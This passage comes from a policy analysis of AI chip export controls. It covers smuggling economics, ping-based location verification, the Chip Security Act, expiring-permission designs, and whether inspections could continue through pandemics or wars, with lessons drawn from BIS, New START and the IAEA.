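Officials are probably far below these levels. Even in Operation Gatekeeper, where they caught the ring, they seized hardware and cash worth only about 31% of the alleged exports. If they detect a quarter of all smuggling and seize 31% of what they detect, they seize about 8% overall, and a 9% markup would cover that loss. Both inputs are rough, but even if the true seizure rate were twice as high, smugglers would still profit at every markup in the table.

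This calculation leaves out what smugglers pay for shipping, brokers and front companies, and the risk of prison. Hsu faced up to ten years. If each seizure cost the smuggler an extra 100 in fines and expected prison time, the break-even share would fall from 33% to 20% at a resale price of 150, and from 60% to 43% at 250. Penalties are therefore a cheap way to make up for a low seizure rate, but only if courts can reach the people who organise the smuggling.

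One seizure can also lead to others. Once investigators identify a front company, they can block all of its later orders and trace the earlier ones. A smuggler may therefore go a year without losses and then lose the whole business. This makes large, long-running rings more vulnerable than the break-even share suggests, and favours small sellers who close down after a few deals.

### What a shortage would change

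A shortage raises the price of chips everywhere, which by itself does not make smuggling more attractive. If the legal price rises from 100 to 200 and the Chinese price from 150 to 300, smugglers still break even if they lose 33% of their chips, although they make twice the profit on each chip they sell. Smuggling becomes much more attractive when the price rises faster in China than elsewhere. That could happen if export rules tightened, or if other countries kept the remaining chips for themselves in a crisis.

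In April 2025 the United States began to require licences for the H20, the weaker Nvidia chip that Chinese companies had been buying legally. Smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites. After the US government lifted the restriction in July, demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall. The timing suggests that the restriction had increased this demand, but Blackwell chips were also becoming available in those months, and many buyers wanted them more than any chip they could buy legally.

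The smuggler also has to find chips. In 2026 large cloud companies had booked most new supply far in advance, and a front company with no track record would have to compete with them. If that competition forced the smuggler to pay 150 for a chip that resold at 250, the break-even share would be 40% instead of 60%. A shortage could therefore reduce the number of smuggled chips even as each one became more profitable.

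Smugglers could get around this limit by buying used chips. A data centre owner outside the United States might make more money by selling three-year-old H100s to a broker than by running them, and export records would only show where the chips were first sent. If Taiwan's factories stopped, used chips would become the main source for smugglers. Investigators would then have to watch thousands of owners as well as the companies that sell new chips.

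A shortage would also make suspicious orders harder to recognise. A buyer who pays well above the list price through an unfamiliar distributor normally stands out, but when chips are scarce, universities and start-ups buy this way too. BIS would receive more tips, and a smaller share of them would lead to smugglers.

Agents can't clear a backlog quickly. Suppose a team can investigate ten leads a month and normally receives eight. If a crisis raises the number to 20 for six months, the team will have a backlog of 60 leads. Once the number falls back to eight, the team can clear only two old leads a month, so catching up would take two and a half years. It could concentrate on the largest orders, which makes sense because much of the known smuggling involves a few rings, but smugglers could respond by placing smaller orders.

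The government could reduce some of the enforcement workload by licensing more sales, as it did with the H200. Customers who would have turned to smugglers can then buy legally, which frees agents for other work. But licensing also gives China much of the computing power that enforcement was supposed to keep out. Buyers who want Blackwell chips, which remain off limits, would still have a reason to smuggle.

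### Russia after February 2022

Russia shows how quickly trade can adapt to export controls during a war. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and more than 30 allies banned sales of chips and many other electronics to Russia. That June, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said worldwide chip exports to Russia had fallen by about 90%.

The fall did not last, as traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and elsewhere took over much of the business. Economists in Kyiv calculated that in the first ten months of 2023, Russia's imports of the goods most useful for weapons were only about 10% below their pre-war level. But economists at Finland's central bank found that Chinese exporters raised prices for controlled goods by nearly 90% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with about 10% for other countries.

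So the controls on Russia caused a severe shortage for some months and then worked more like a tax. Smuggling AI chips into China could follow the same course if enough countries refused to help the United States. But many of the traders supplying Russia broke no laws in their own countries and had little fear of arrest, whereas Singapore and Taiwan have both prosecuted people over AI chips.

The goods are also different. Missiles and drones use small, cheap chips that also go into washing machines and cars. Dozens of companies make them, and a courier can carry thousands in a suitcase. An AI server usually holds eight processors, weighs over 100 kilograms and costs several hundred thousand dollars. Few companies build these servers, and each server has a serial number. A large cluster also needs a building with a lot of power and cooling. A country can keep a weapons factory running with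 irregular deliveries of parts, but training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of matching chips in one place.

Servers can be smuggled despite their size. More than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. At eight chips per server, that is only about 1,000 servers, or a few a day.

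AI chips are also harder to control than the chips Russia uses in its missiles, in that a smuggled AI chip can work for years. Russia uses up its missile chips and has to keep buying more, which gives investigators new shipments to look for. Arresting an AI chip smuggler 18 months after a delivery does little to reduce the computing power already in China.

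## Would remote location checks keep working in a crisis?

If exported chips regularly reported roughly where they were, officials could start looking for a missing one within days. But remote location checks use the internet, and a war or natural disaster could cut connections just as smuggling was rising. Officials could still rely on a fast reply from a chip, but they would get many more slow and missing replies than usual and learn very little from most of them.

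### How a timing signal limits where a chip can be

Ping-based location verification measures how long a signal takes to reach a chip and come back. A government or trusted company runs a "landmark" server at a known place. The server sends the chip a new random number, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its circuitry and returns it. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records the delay. Transformer reports that modern AI chips can already identify themselves this way, and that researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100.

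Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so a chip that replies in *t* milliseconds is at most 100*t* km from the server. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km away and cannot be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore. Radio signals travel faster, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious official might set the limit for the same reply at 750 km, which still rules out Hong Kong.

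A slow reply proves much less. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay, which can make a nearby chip look distant but can't make a distant one look near. A reply after 30 milliseconds means the chip is within 3,000 km of Singapore, a range that includes Hong Kong, but the chip could also be in Singapore itself on a congested network.

The method is harder to use close to a border. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so even with a server right beside it, a chip on that part of Taiwan's coast would have to reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to show that it wasn't in mainland China.

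Satellite positioning is more precise, but GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. They are also easier to fake than timing signals, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The estimate of under $1 million is plausible only with far fewer servers or with ones that cloud companies already operate, as in the H100 demonstration. Both estimates are far below the $2.5 billion value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

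### How CSET compared the methods

In a 2026 report for CSET, the Georgetown research centre, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five types of method for locating chips. Feldgoise told Tavenner they were physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, the timing method, and estimates from the networks a chip connects to.

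The researchers looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They concluded that only physical inspections and ping-based verification currently meet all four criteria. The others are not secure enough, and some are also inaccurate or hard to verify. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria.

The researchers compared the two qualifying methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the other method. This suggests that the result does not depend on one favorable set of assumptions. But all of the scenarios come from a model, so running more of them adds no new evidence about how smugglers behave.

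Cost per chip found is also a poor predictor of how well a method will work in a crisis. A cheap signal finds nothing if it cannot reach the chip, so an expensive inspection may be better at a site that has lost its connection. Feldgoise acknowledged that ping-based verification has serious limitations and recommended supplementing it with inspections, especially to follow up leads. He expects location checks to deter some smuggling but thinks no one can know how much.

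### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. It is now part of the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Until the bill passes, the Act's inclusion is not certain. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed a similar export-control measure from that year's defence bill.

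*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) sets out the terms of the Act as Huizenga offered it in June, as an addition to the defence bill. The final wording may differ. In this version, the Commerce Department could accept regular on-site audits, ping-based checks, or statements from a reliable company that it still controls all its chips. The department could also approve other methods and set different requirements for different regions and companies.

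| Step | Deadline | If the Act becomes law in mid-December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on suitable methods | 210 days after enactment | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule takes effect for chips sent abroad | One year | December 2027 |
| Commerce first assesses stronger methods | Two years | December 2028 |
| Commerce may require the stronger methods | Two years after the assessment | December 2030 |

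The original bill of May 2025 allowed 180 days for the first requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the new deadlines are far too long and suspects that industry pressure extended them. A one-year deadline is at least realistic, since Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes a range of checks that could be in place within about a year. But if a crisis began in mid-2027, most exporters would still not be legally required to use any of them.

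The bill's reporting requirement also became weaker. The March 2026 version, which Rehman quotes, required Commerce to make companies report when a check could not confirm that a chip was still outside a forbidden country. Under Huizenga's June text, the rule only "may include" this duty. Without it, a company could go months without telling BIS that its chips had stopped replying. Commerce may also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, but does not have to. In a crisis, that record would show officials where each chip was before the connection failed.

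Industry groups have opposed the Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the House bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", but had never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

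Foster wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so his account is not conclusive. It does fit the H100 demonstration and Nvidia's later decision to make certain overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are, which IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported two weeks afterwards. The claim that location checks are "infeasible" therefore looks wrong, but it is fair to call them "untested", because a demonstration on a few chips does not show how the method would work on millions of them, let alone during a network failure.

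Another objection is that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might serve an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is correct. A location check can catch a chip that has moved, but it does nothing about a barred customer who rents the chip where it is. BIS tried to address this problem with its remote-access rule in November.

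### When cables and servers fail

Suppose a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, normally replies to a Singapore server in 6 milliseconds. Then the direct cable breaks, and the network sends the signal through Hong Kong. It now travels about 5,100 km each way, so the reply takes at least 51 milliseconds. The measurement is still correct, but officials can now conclude only that the chip is within 5,100 km of Singapore. That area includes most of China, so they can no longer rule out that the chip was moved there.

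A landmark server in Kuala Lumpur would solve this problem. It could keep timing nearby chips even if Malaysia lost its links to the rest of the world, then store the signed results and send them later. At one kilobyte per result, daily checks on 100,000 chips would produce 100 megabytes a day, which a satellite link could easily carry. Extra servers near large clusters are therefore a cheap way to prepare for broken cables.

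Nearby servers would not help in every crisis. A blackout could stop them along with the data centre. Officials also have to be sure that each server is still where they put it, because they measure every distance from there. They might not be sure of this in a city under attack or occupation. Spreading the servers across several buildings would protect against a fire in one building, but not against the loss of the whole city.

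A chip without power cannot reply to a location check. It may be in a crate, on a shelf as a spare, or in a data centre without electricity or cooling. This is a gap even in normal times, because smugglers usually divert chips in transit, before anyone has switched them on. The gap would grow in a crisis if owners packed up their servers and moved them out of danger.

Some data centres, including military ones, deliberately stay offline. The CAIS Action Fund campaigns for the Chip Security Act, and its publication *The Chip Security Act* suggests on-site audits for these centres. Those audits would depend on inspectors being able to travel.

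Older chips may lack the secure circuitry that the timing method needs, but this is a fairly small problem for now. If total computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old will provide only about 6% of it. According to AI Frontiers, a firmware update (a change to the software built into the chip) would be enough for many newer chips. Location checks therefore depend less on new supply than a safeguard that needs new hardware, because companies could still add them to chips they had already sold if factories stopped.

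The owners of those chips would have to install the update, though, and the June text might not require them to. It applies when someone exports chips or transfers them within a foreign country, so it might not cover chips that stay with the same owner. The text also doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware for location checks. Persuading owners to install an update would be much easier before a crisis than during one, when any interruption to their machines would be costly.

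### How much a missed reply proves

A chip's failure to answer a location check is evidence that it was smuggled only if there are few innocent explanations. Suppose a region has 100,000 licensed chips and smugglers have taken 1,000 of them, none of which replies. On an ordinary day, repairs and faults also silence 500 legitimate chips. Two-thirds of the silent chips have then been smuggled, and investigators should follow up every one. If a cable breaks and silences 30,000 legitimate chips, investigators have 31,000 silent chips to check, of which only about 3% have been smuggled.

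Officials can recover some of the lost information by comparing chips at the same site. If every chip in a data centre stops replying when the local power fails, the power failure is clearly the cause. If 1,800 reply and 200 do not, a broken cable is unlikely to be the reason. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* discusses another option, in which neighbouring systems confirm that they are still together. The systems could do this over the building's own network and keep a log for officials to read once the outside connection returned.

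| What the landmark servers record | What it suggests | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| A fast reply near the approved site | The chip is in the right area | None |
| A slow reply | The chip has moved, or the signal took a longer route | Try other servers |
| No reply from an entire site | A power cut, a network failure or an attack | Check for outages and call the owner |
| No reply from some chips while their neighbours answer | Storage, a fault or diversion | Ask for serial numbers, then inspect |
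| A fast reply to a server far from the approved site | The chip has moved | Investigate immediately |

Moving a chip is not always a crime. During a war, an owner might have evacuated the servers before asking permission, so even after the last result, authorities should question the owner before bringing charges.

Huizenga's text requires Commerce to give companies a reasonable time to verify or repair a failed check before reporting it. A short limit, such as a week, would flood BIS with reports after a major cable break. With a three-month limit, smugglers would have three months before a failed check had to be reported. BIS could avoid this choice by setting a short limit for normal times and pausing it in any region with a confirmed outage. When the connection returned, owners there would have to account for every serial number.

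Commerce could probably write such a pause into its rule, because the June text lets it vary requirements by region. The Act's general waiver would be much less useful in an emergency. It depends partly on harm to American competitiveness and on the volume of rival foreign chips, and Commerce would have to notify Congress 30 days before using it.

### Chips that stop without permission

A safeguard "fails open" if the chip keeps working when the safeguard cannot be reached, and "fails closed" if the chip stops. Ordinary location checks fail open, since a missed reply triggers a warning to officials but leaves the chip running. In a crisis, this keeps chips running for legitimate users and smugglers alike.

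Foster has proposed going further. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* describes his earlier plan to stop chips from starting up unless properly licensed. In November 2026, he said he would introduce a bill in the new year to require licences for operating advanced AI chips, with a check before a chip could connect. Neither description covers what should happen if the licensing authority becomes unreachable.

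One possible design gives each chip a permission that expires. Before the permission expires, the chip contacts the authority, which confirms that the owner still has a valid licence and that the chip is where it should be. The authority then signs a new permission and sends it back. A chip without a current permission stops working or runs much more slowly.

The effect of an outage depends heavily on how long each permission lasts. If permissions last 30 days and chips renew them on evenly spread dates, losing the authority would stop half the chips within 15 days and the rest within 30. If permissions last 90 days and chips renew them every week, every chip would keep working for at least 83 days after the connection fails. A smuggler who steals a chip would also get up to 90 days of use. That is about 6% of the 3.9 years that developers typically use a chip to train leading models, so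 longer permissions would protect honest users while weakening enforcement only slightly.

Failing closed helps most when officials cannot recover a chip. Prosecutors can do little about a smuggled cluster already running in China, but expired permissions could make it useless. The same would apply to a data centre that an invading army captured intact. However, a well-resourced opponent may find a way to defeat either design. Officials lose information when a location check fails, but an attacker who gained control of the permissions could shut down every legitimate chip that relied on them.

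The Chip Security Act does not take this step. The June text says only that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which would limit where the chip works. The Act does not stop a chip designer from adding one voluntarily, and it leaves Commerce's other export-control powers unchanged. CAIS Action Fund therefore overstates the text when it describes the Act as explicitly forbidding kill switches.

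### What a loss of contact would do to allies

If chips kept running when they couldn't reach the authority (failed open), allied users would notice almost nothing. If they stopped running (failed closed), the damage would depend on what the chips had been doing and how long the outage lasted.

A hospital might use AI to read scans or sort urgent cases. If the chips stopped, staff would return to older methods and patients would wait longer. Some patients could suffer serious harm if the hospital had come to rely on AI and no longer had enough radiologists. Regulators could exempt small installations at little risk, because a hospital's own AI server might hold only eight chips, far too few to train a leading model. This exemption would not protect a hospital that rented computing power from a large cloud company, so the cloud company's permission would need to cover essential services during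 an outage.

An army would have more reason to refuse such chips. Its most sensitive computers often have no internet connection, so they could not renew a permission remotely, and its commanders would not want a foreign official to decide whether those computers worked. An enemy could also disable the chips without reaching a data centre, by attacking the authority that renews permissions or the cables leading to it. Military users would therefore need chips that keep working when they cannot renew permission, and their own government would need to count the chips regularly. Some military chips could still go missing, which would leave a gap in the system.

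For an AI company, the losses would be mainly financial. Developers save their progress during training, so they might lose only hours of work in a sudden stop, but they could not continue until the permissions returned. An idle cluster of 100,000 H100s would cost about $2.3 million a day, based on its purchase price spread over four years and not counting lost customers.

If the rule covered only exported chips, as the Chip Security Act does, data centres in the United States would keep running while those in allied countries stopped. Allied governments would also have to consider that Washington might deliberately withhold permissions during a dispute. China already makes a similar accusation. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) notes that in July 2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about claims that its chips contained location tracking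 and could "remotely shut down the technology". Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches or backdoors, but this would be much harder to deny if American law required expiring permissions. Some buyers might then prefer weaker Chinese chips that they could control themselves.

Giving allied governments the power to renew permissions would reduce this fear. A chip in Japan could keep working if it lost contact with Washington but could still reach Tokyo. The United States would have to accept that Japan could also keep chips running when Washington wanted them stopped, and each additional authority would be another target for thieves. Without such an arrangement, though, an ally would be buying computers that might stop working during an emergency, when it most needed them.

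## Can inspections continue through a pandemic or a war?

Inspections can continue through a pandemic if the inspectors already live nearby, or if the host country has a firm duty to let them in. BIS carried out almost as many end-use checks in 2020 as in a normal year, whereas US and Russian nuclear inspectors stopped visiting each other's bases that March and never went back. Inspecting during a war is harder, because a government can shut inspectors out and move equipment while they are away. Inspections can also fail in peacetime. In August 2025 auditors counted 2,107 AI servers for a buyer in Southeast Asia, but prosecutors allege that the servers were fakes.

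### What happens in an end-use check

BIS checks some buyers before it grants a licence and others after the goods arrive. Its staff have to choose which buyers to visit, and that choice matters even more when a crisis limits the number of visits. *BIS End Users* (2020), a report by the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, which audits BIS, found that BIS could not adequately tell whether its checks in fiscal years 2015–2017 had met its own targeting criteria.

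The host government then has to agree, because American officials have no general right to enter buildings abroad. In April 2004, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and China's commerce ministry agreed on procedures for these visits. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Reforms Sought by Key Lawmaker* describes a proposal to renegotiate that agreement on the grounds that it stops BIS from conducting checks on its own terms and schedule.

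Once on site, the officer counts the goods, compares their serial numbers with the export records and asks who is using them. If something is wrong, or if the officer can't get in, BIS can refuse future licences, put the buyer on a restricted list or open an investigation. About a quarter of checks led to follow-up of this kind in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. That share includes checks that BIS could not make, so it is not a diversion rate.

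### BIS checks before, during and after COVID-19

| Year | End-use checks | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Over 1,000 | 50 |
| 2020 | 987 | 37 |
| 2021 | 1,030 | 49 |
| 2022 | 1,151 | 54 |
| 2023 | 1,509 | 62 |
| 2024 | Over 1,440 | 60 |

The 2018 figures come from Visual Compliance, which sells export-screening software, and the 2024 figures from the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). The 2020 and 2021 figures come from *Export Enforcement Measures on the Rise* and *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump*, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summaries of BIS's annual reports. Fiscal year 2020 began in October 2019, so nearly half of it came before the lockdowns. Fiscal year 2021 is a better test, and BIS made slightly more checks that year than the year before.

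The pandemic seems to have affected where officers went more than how many checks they made. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2022 President's Budget Submission* (2021) says export control officers were based in Beijing, Dubai, Frankfurt, Hong Kong, Istanbul, New Delhi and Singapore, and agents from the United States sometimes joined them. More than three-quarters of the checks in fiscal year 2020 took place in the seven countries and territories that host these posts. An officer in Dubai could visit a local warehouse without crossing a border, but checks in countries with no resident officer had to wait for flights to resume.

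Officers at these few posts made about 79% of the year's checks, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. Each post averaged roughly 170 checks, or more than three a week, covering all kinds of controlled goods. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that BIS lacked the money to make enough checks abroad. In fiscal year 2021, its whole enforcement branch had a travel budget of $619,000, about the release price of 18 H100s.

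The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can move people quickly when flights are running. After Russia invaded Ukraine, it sent temporary officers to Finland, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Taiwan. These officers made about 160 checks in fiscal year 2022, 14% of the total, according to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2022*. WorldECR (2024) reported that BIS had placed new officers in Taiwan and Finland by December 2024.

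A government can also use a crisis as an excuse for delay. In October 2022, BIS announced that it would put a buyer on its Unverified List, and then on the Entity List, if the host government kept preventing checks. BIS credits this policy with clearing a backlog of checks in China. The threat worked because Chinese companies wanted to keep buying American goods. If AI chip production stopped, the threat of losing access to new chips would be much weaker.

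### How 2,107 servers passed a count

The count of 2,107 servers in the Super Micro case, which appears in court records described by EconoTimes, came from an audit by Super Micro's own compliance team, not a US government inspection. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants had filled the buyer's rented warehouse with "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of machines that had already gone to China.

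Prosecutors allege that the defendants also influenced the audit. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes claims that Steven Chang, the head of Super Micro's Taiwan office, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases, which suggested that the buyer had enough data centre space for everything it was purchasing.

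That December, the Commerce Department planned its own inspection. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded the broker Willy Sun and another man using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attach them to dummies and their boxes. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Sun has since pleaded guilty, but the charges against the other defendants remain allegations.

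If the allegations are true, the auditors were wrong to trust boxes and stickers, which are much easier to fake than a working chip. An inspector can detect a dummy immediately by switching the server on and requesting a signed reply from its chips, as in the ping-based method.

Inspectors could test a random sample of machines instead of every one. Suppose that 10% of 2,107 servers are dummies and an inspector switches on 30 at random. The chance that all 30 are genuine is about 0.9^30, or 4%, so the inspector has a 96% chance of finding a dummy. To catch a smaller theft, in which only 1% of the servers are dummies, the inspector would have to test about 280 for a 95% chance of finding one. The inspector also has to choose the sample, since a dishonest owner would offer only servers that work.

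### Why the New START inspections never resumed

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and allowed each to make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Inspectors named the base they wanted to see only after landing in the country. At a missile base, the hosts told them how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. Every missile had a unique identifier, like a server's serial number.

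The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. They continued to exchange data and notify each other when they moved missiles, and in February 2021 they extended the treaty for five years. But they had not fixed a date for inspections to restart. When the United States tried to resume them in 2022, Russia refused, arguing that Western sanctions on flights and visas would keep its inspectors from travelling. The US government denied this.

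By then Russia was at war in Ukraine, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Data exchanges soon stopped too. The treaty expired in February 2026, almost six years after the last inspection.

Satellites kept working throughout and could count missile silos and submarines, but they could not replace the visits because they cannot see how many warheads are inside a missile. In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2022.

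The pandemic caused the pause in inspections, but it became permanent for political reasons. If the pause had ended automatically after, say, 90 days, Russia would have had to refuse inspections openly in 2020 or agree to a new delay, but it still could have refused to admit inspectors in 2022.

### How nuclear inspectors worked through 2020

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, kept inspecting during the pandemic in 2020. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have to accept its inspectors, so a closed border did not end the obligation, and the host government had to help inspectors get in.

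With few commercial flights available, the IAEA chartered aircraft for its inspectors for the first time. Many inspectors had to quarantine for up to two weeks on arrival. A one-week visit could therefore take three weeks, so the agency kept inspectors abroad for longer and combined visits. Its regional offices in Tokyo and Toronto also reduced travel from its headquarters in Vienna.

Cameras and electronic seals already installed at nuclear sites helped the IAEA monitor the sites between visits. The IAEA also had rules on which visits could wait. Its goal is to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a country could quickly use either in a bomb. For low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing, the goal is a year. The IAEA reported that it completed its most time-critical field work in 2020 but postponed some less urgent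 visits and equipment work.

### Inspectors in a war zone

Russian forces captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022, and within days the IAEA lost the data that its monitoring equipment there sent to Vienna. The agency did not get a team into the plant until September. It has kept experts there since, and they have to cross the front line to change shifts. Fighting has delayed some rotations, and one team had to stay weeks longer than planned as a result. The Russians have also kept the experts out of parts of the plant at times.

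Inspectors did worse in Iran. They were in the country when Israel attacked in June 2025, but Iran then suspended cooperation, and the IAEA withdrew them in early July. The agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites but not to the main bombed ones, and in November 2025 the IAEA said it had lost track of the uranium. An AI cluster could disappear in the same way, because it is also valuable and movable.

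### What kept inspections going

| | Right of access | Remote monitoring | Inspectors nearby | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, 2020–2021 | Host government had to agree | Little | Officers in seven countries | Continued, in fewer countries at first |
| New START | Treaty right, until Russia refused | Satellites and exchanges of data | None | Stopped in March 2020 |
| IAEA, 2020 | Binding agreements | Cameras and seals at many sites | Two regional offices | Continued, with delays |
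| IAEA at Zaporizhzhia | Depended on the occupying forces | Failed in March 2022 | Resident team from September 2022 | Resumed, with some areas closed |
| IAEA in Iran, 2025 | Binding agreement, but Iran suspended cooperation | Limited | Present when the war began | Stopped at the bombed sites |

Legal rights helped the IAEA through the pandemic, but Russia and Iran both refused visits despite their treaty obligations. Resident staff best explain BIS's steady numbers, and New START had no resident staff. The earlier START treaty allowed American monitors to live beside a Russian missile factory at Votkinsk until 2009. A similar arrangement would have made quarantine easier to handle in 2020, though Russia could still have expelled the monitors after it invaded Ukraine.

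Political will mattered most when the host country had something to gain from keeping inspectors out. Malaysia or the UAE would have more to lose by refusing them than Russia did, since their data centres depend on American chips. Both would probably cooperate in a pandemic. In a regional war, a friendly government might want to help but be unable to protect the inspectors. Inspections between governments at war with each other are even harder.

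### How far this applies to data centres

Large AI data centres are few enough for BIS to visit. With a tenth of the number of checks it made in fiscal year 2023, it could visit about 75 sites twice a year. But checking a site with 100,000 chips takes far longer than visiting a small company, so BIS would need more staff as well as better priorities. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar expects that even this would leave it short of resources.

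Unlike a missile silo, a server is easy to move. At 100 kg each, 2,107 servers weigh about 211 tonnes, or around eleven full lorry loads. A thief who knew the schedule could remove them just after an inspection. Inspectors who came every six months might not notice until their next visit. If a lockdown cancelled two visits in a row, the delay could reach 18 months. Random inspection dates would make theft riskier, but they don't help when all travel has stopped.

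Private ownership makes access more complicated. A data centre company may have promised its customers confidentiality and may not want American officials near their equipment. BIS has much more bargaining power before the chips ship than during a crisis, so it could make access a condition of the export licence and ask the host government for standing permission before delivery. It could also agree with the host government in advance that any pause in visits must expire unless both governments renew it.

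BIS could also let private auditors do some of the visits. Avellar suggests that it accredit independent auditors, which it does not yet do. Auditors who live in the host country could keep working when borders close. But the Super Micro case shows why the owner shouldn't choose or pay them directly. BIS could assign them at random from an approved list and repeat a few of their inspections itself.

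### What can replace a visit

A video inspection is the closest substitute for an in-person one. An officer in Washington can tell a local employee which rack to open and which serial number to show. Avellar warns that owners could stage these tours or use AI to fake the video, so the officer should also send a fresh random number for the chips to sign. Permanent cameras are harder for owners to prepare for. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips once and then install cameras to check that none leave. In the Super Micro case, cameras recorded the alleged sticker swapping, but the footage would have stopped the deception only if someone had watched it in time.

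Tamper-evident seals work best on servers that nobody needs to open. A seal on a crate can show whether anyone opened it in transit, when the chips inside cannot respond to a location check. Sealing a rack in a working data centre is less practical because technicians need to replace faulty parts, and officials would soon have a long list of seals broken for legitimate repairs. A seal also cannot show whether the crate held real chips or dummies when it was closed.

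Electricity records would have helped expose the replica servers in the Super Micro case. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 2,107 of them would need about 21 megawatts when busy, while a warehouse full of replicas would use almost no power. Power records are much less useful for detecting a small theft. Removing 5% of the servers would cut demand by about 1 megawatt, which could look like an ordinary change in workload. Scher and Thiergart also think it would be hard to tell from power use what the chips are doing, especially if a government is trying to hide it.

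Satellite images can show whether a data centre exists, whether its cooling equipment is running and whether a strike has damaged it. They would expose a false lease for a building that did not exist. But they cannot identify the servers inside, and a few lorries at a loading bay look the same whether they are delivering food or removing chips.

The best way to check a site that inspectors cannot reach is probably to combine signed replies from the chips, power records from the electricity company and a visit by a local auditor. Each relies on different evidence, so an owner would have to falsify all three kinds. CSET found that physical inspections are never cheaper than ping-based checks, which supports saving visits for sites where the other evidence conflicts. A war could disable all three checks at once by cutting the power and the network and making the roads unsafe. Officials would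 then have only satellite images and the last list of serial numbers until someone could go back inside.

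## Do compute thresholds still work when chips are scarce?

Compute thresholds do not depend on where chips are, so regulators can apply them without border checks or visits to data centres. A chip shortage rarely changes which models exceed the threshold, because a developer with half as many chips can do the same training in twice the time. The bigger problem is that algorithms keep improving during a shortage, so developers can build equally capable models with less computation and stay below the threshold.

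### The thresholds now in law

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate total training compute before the main training run, so the notice can arrive before training starts.

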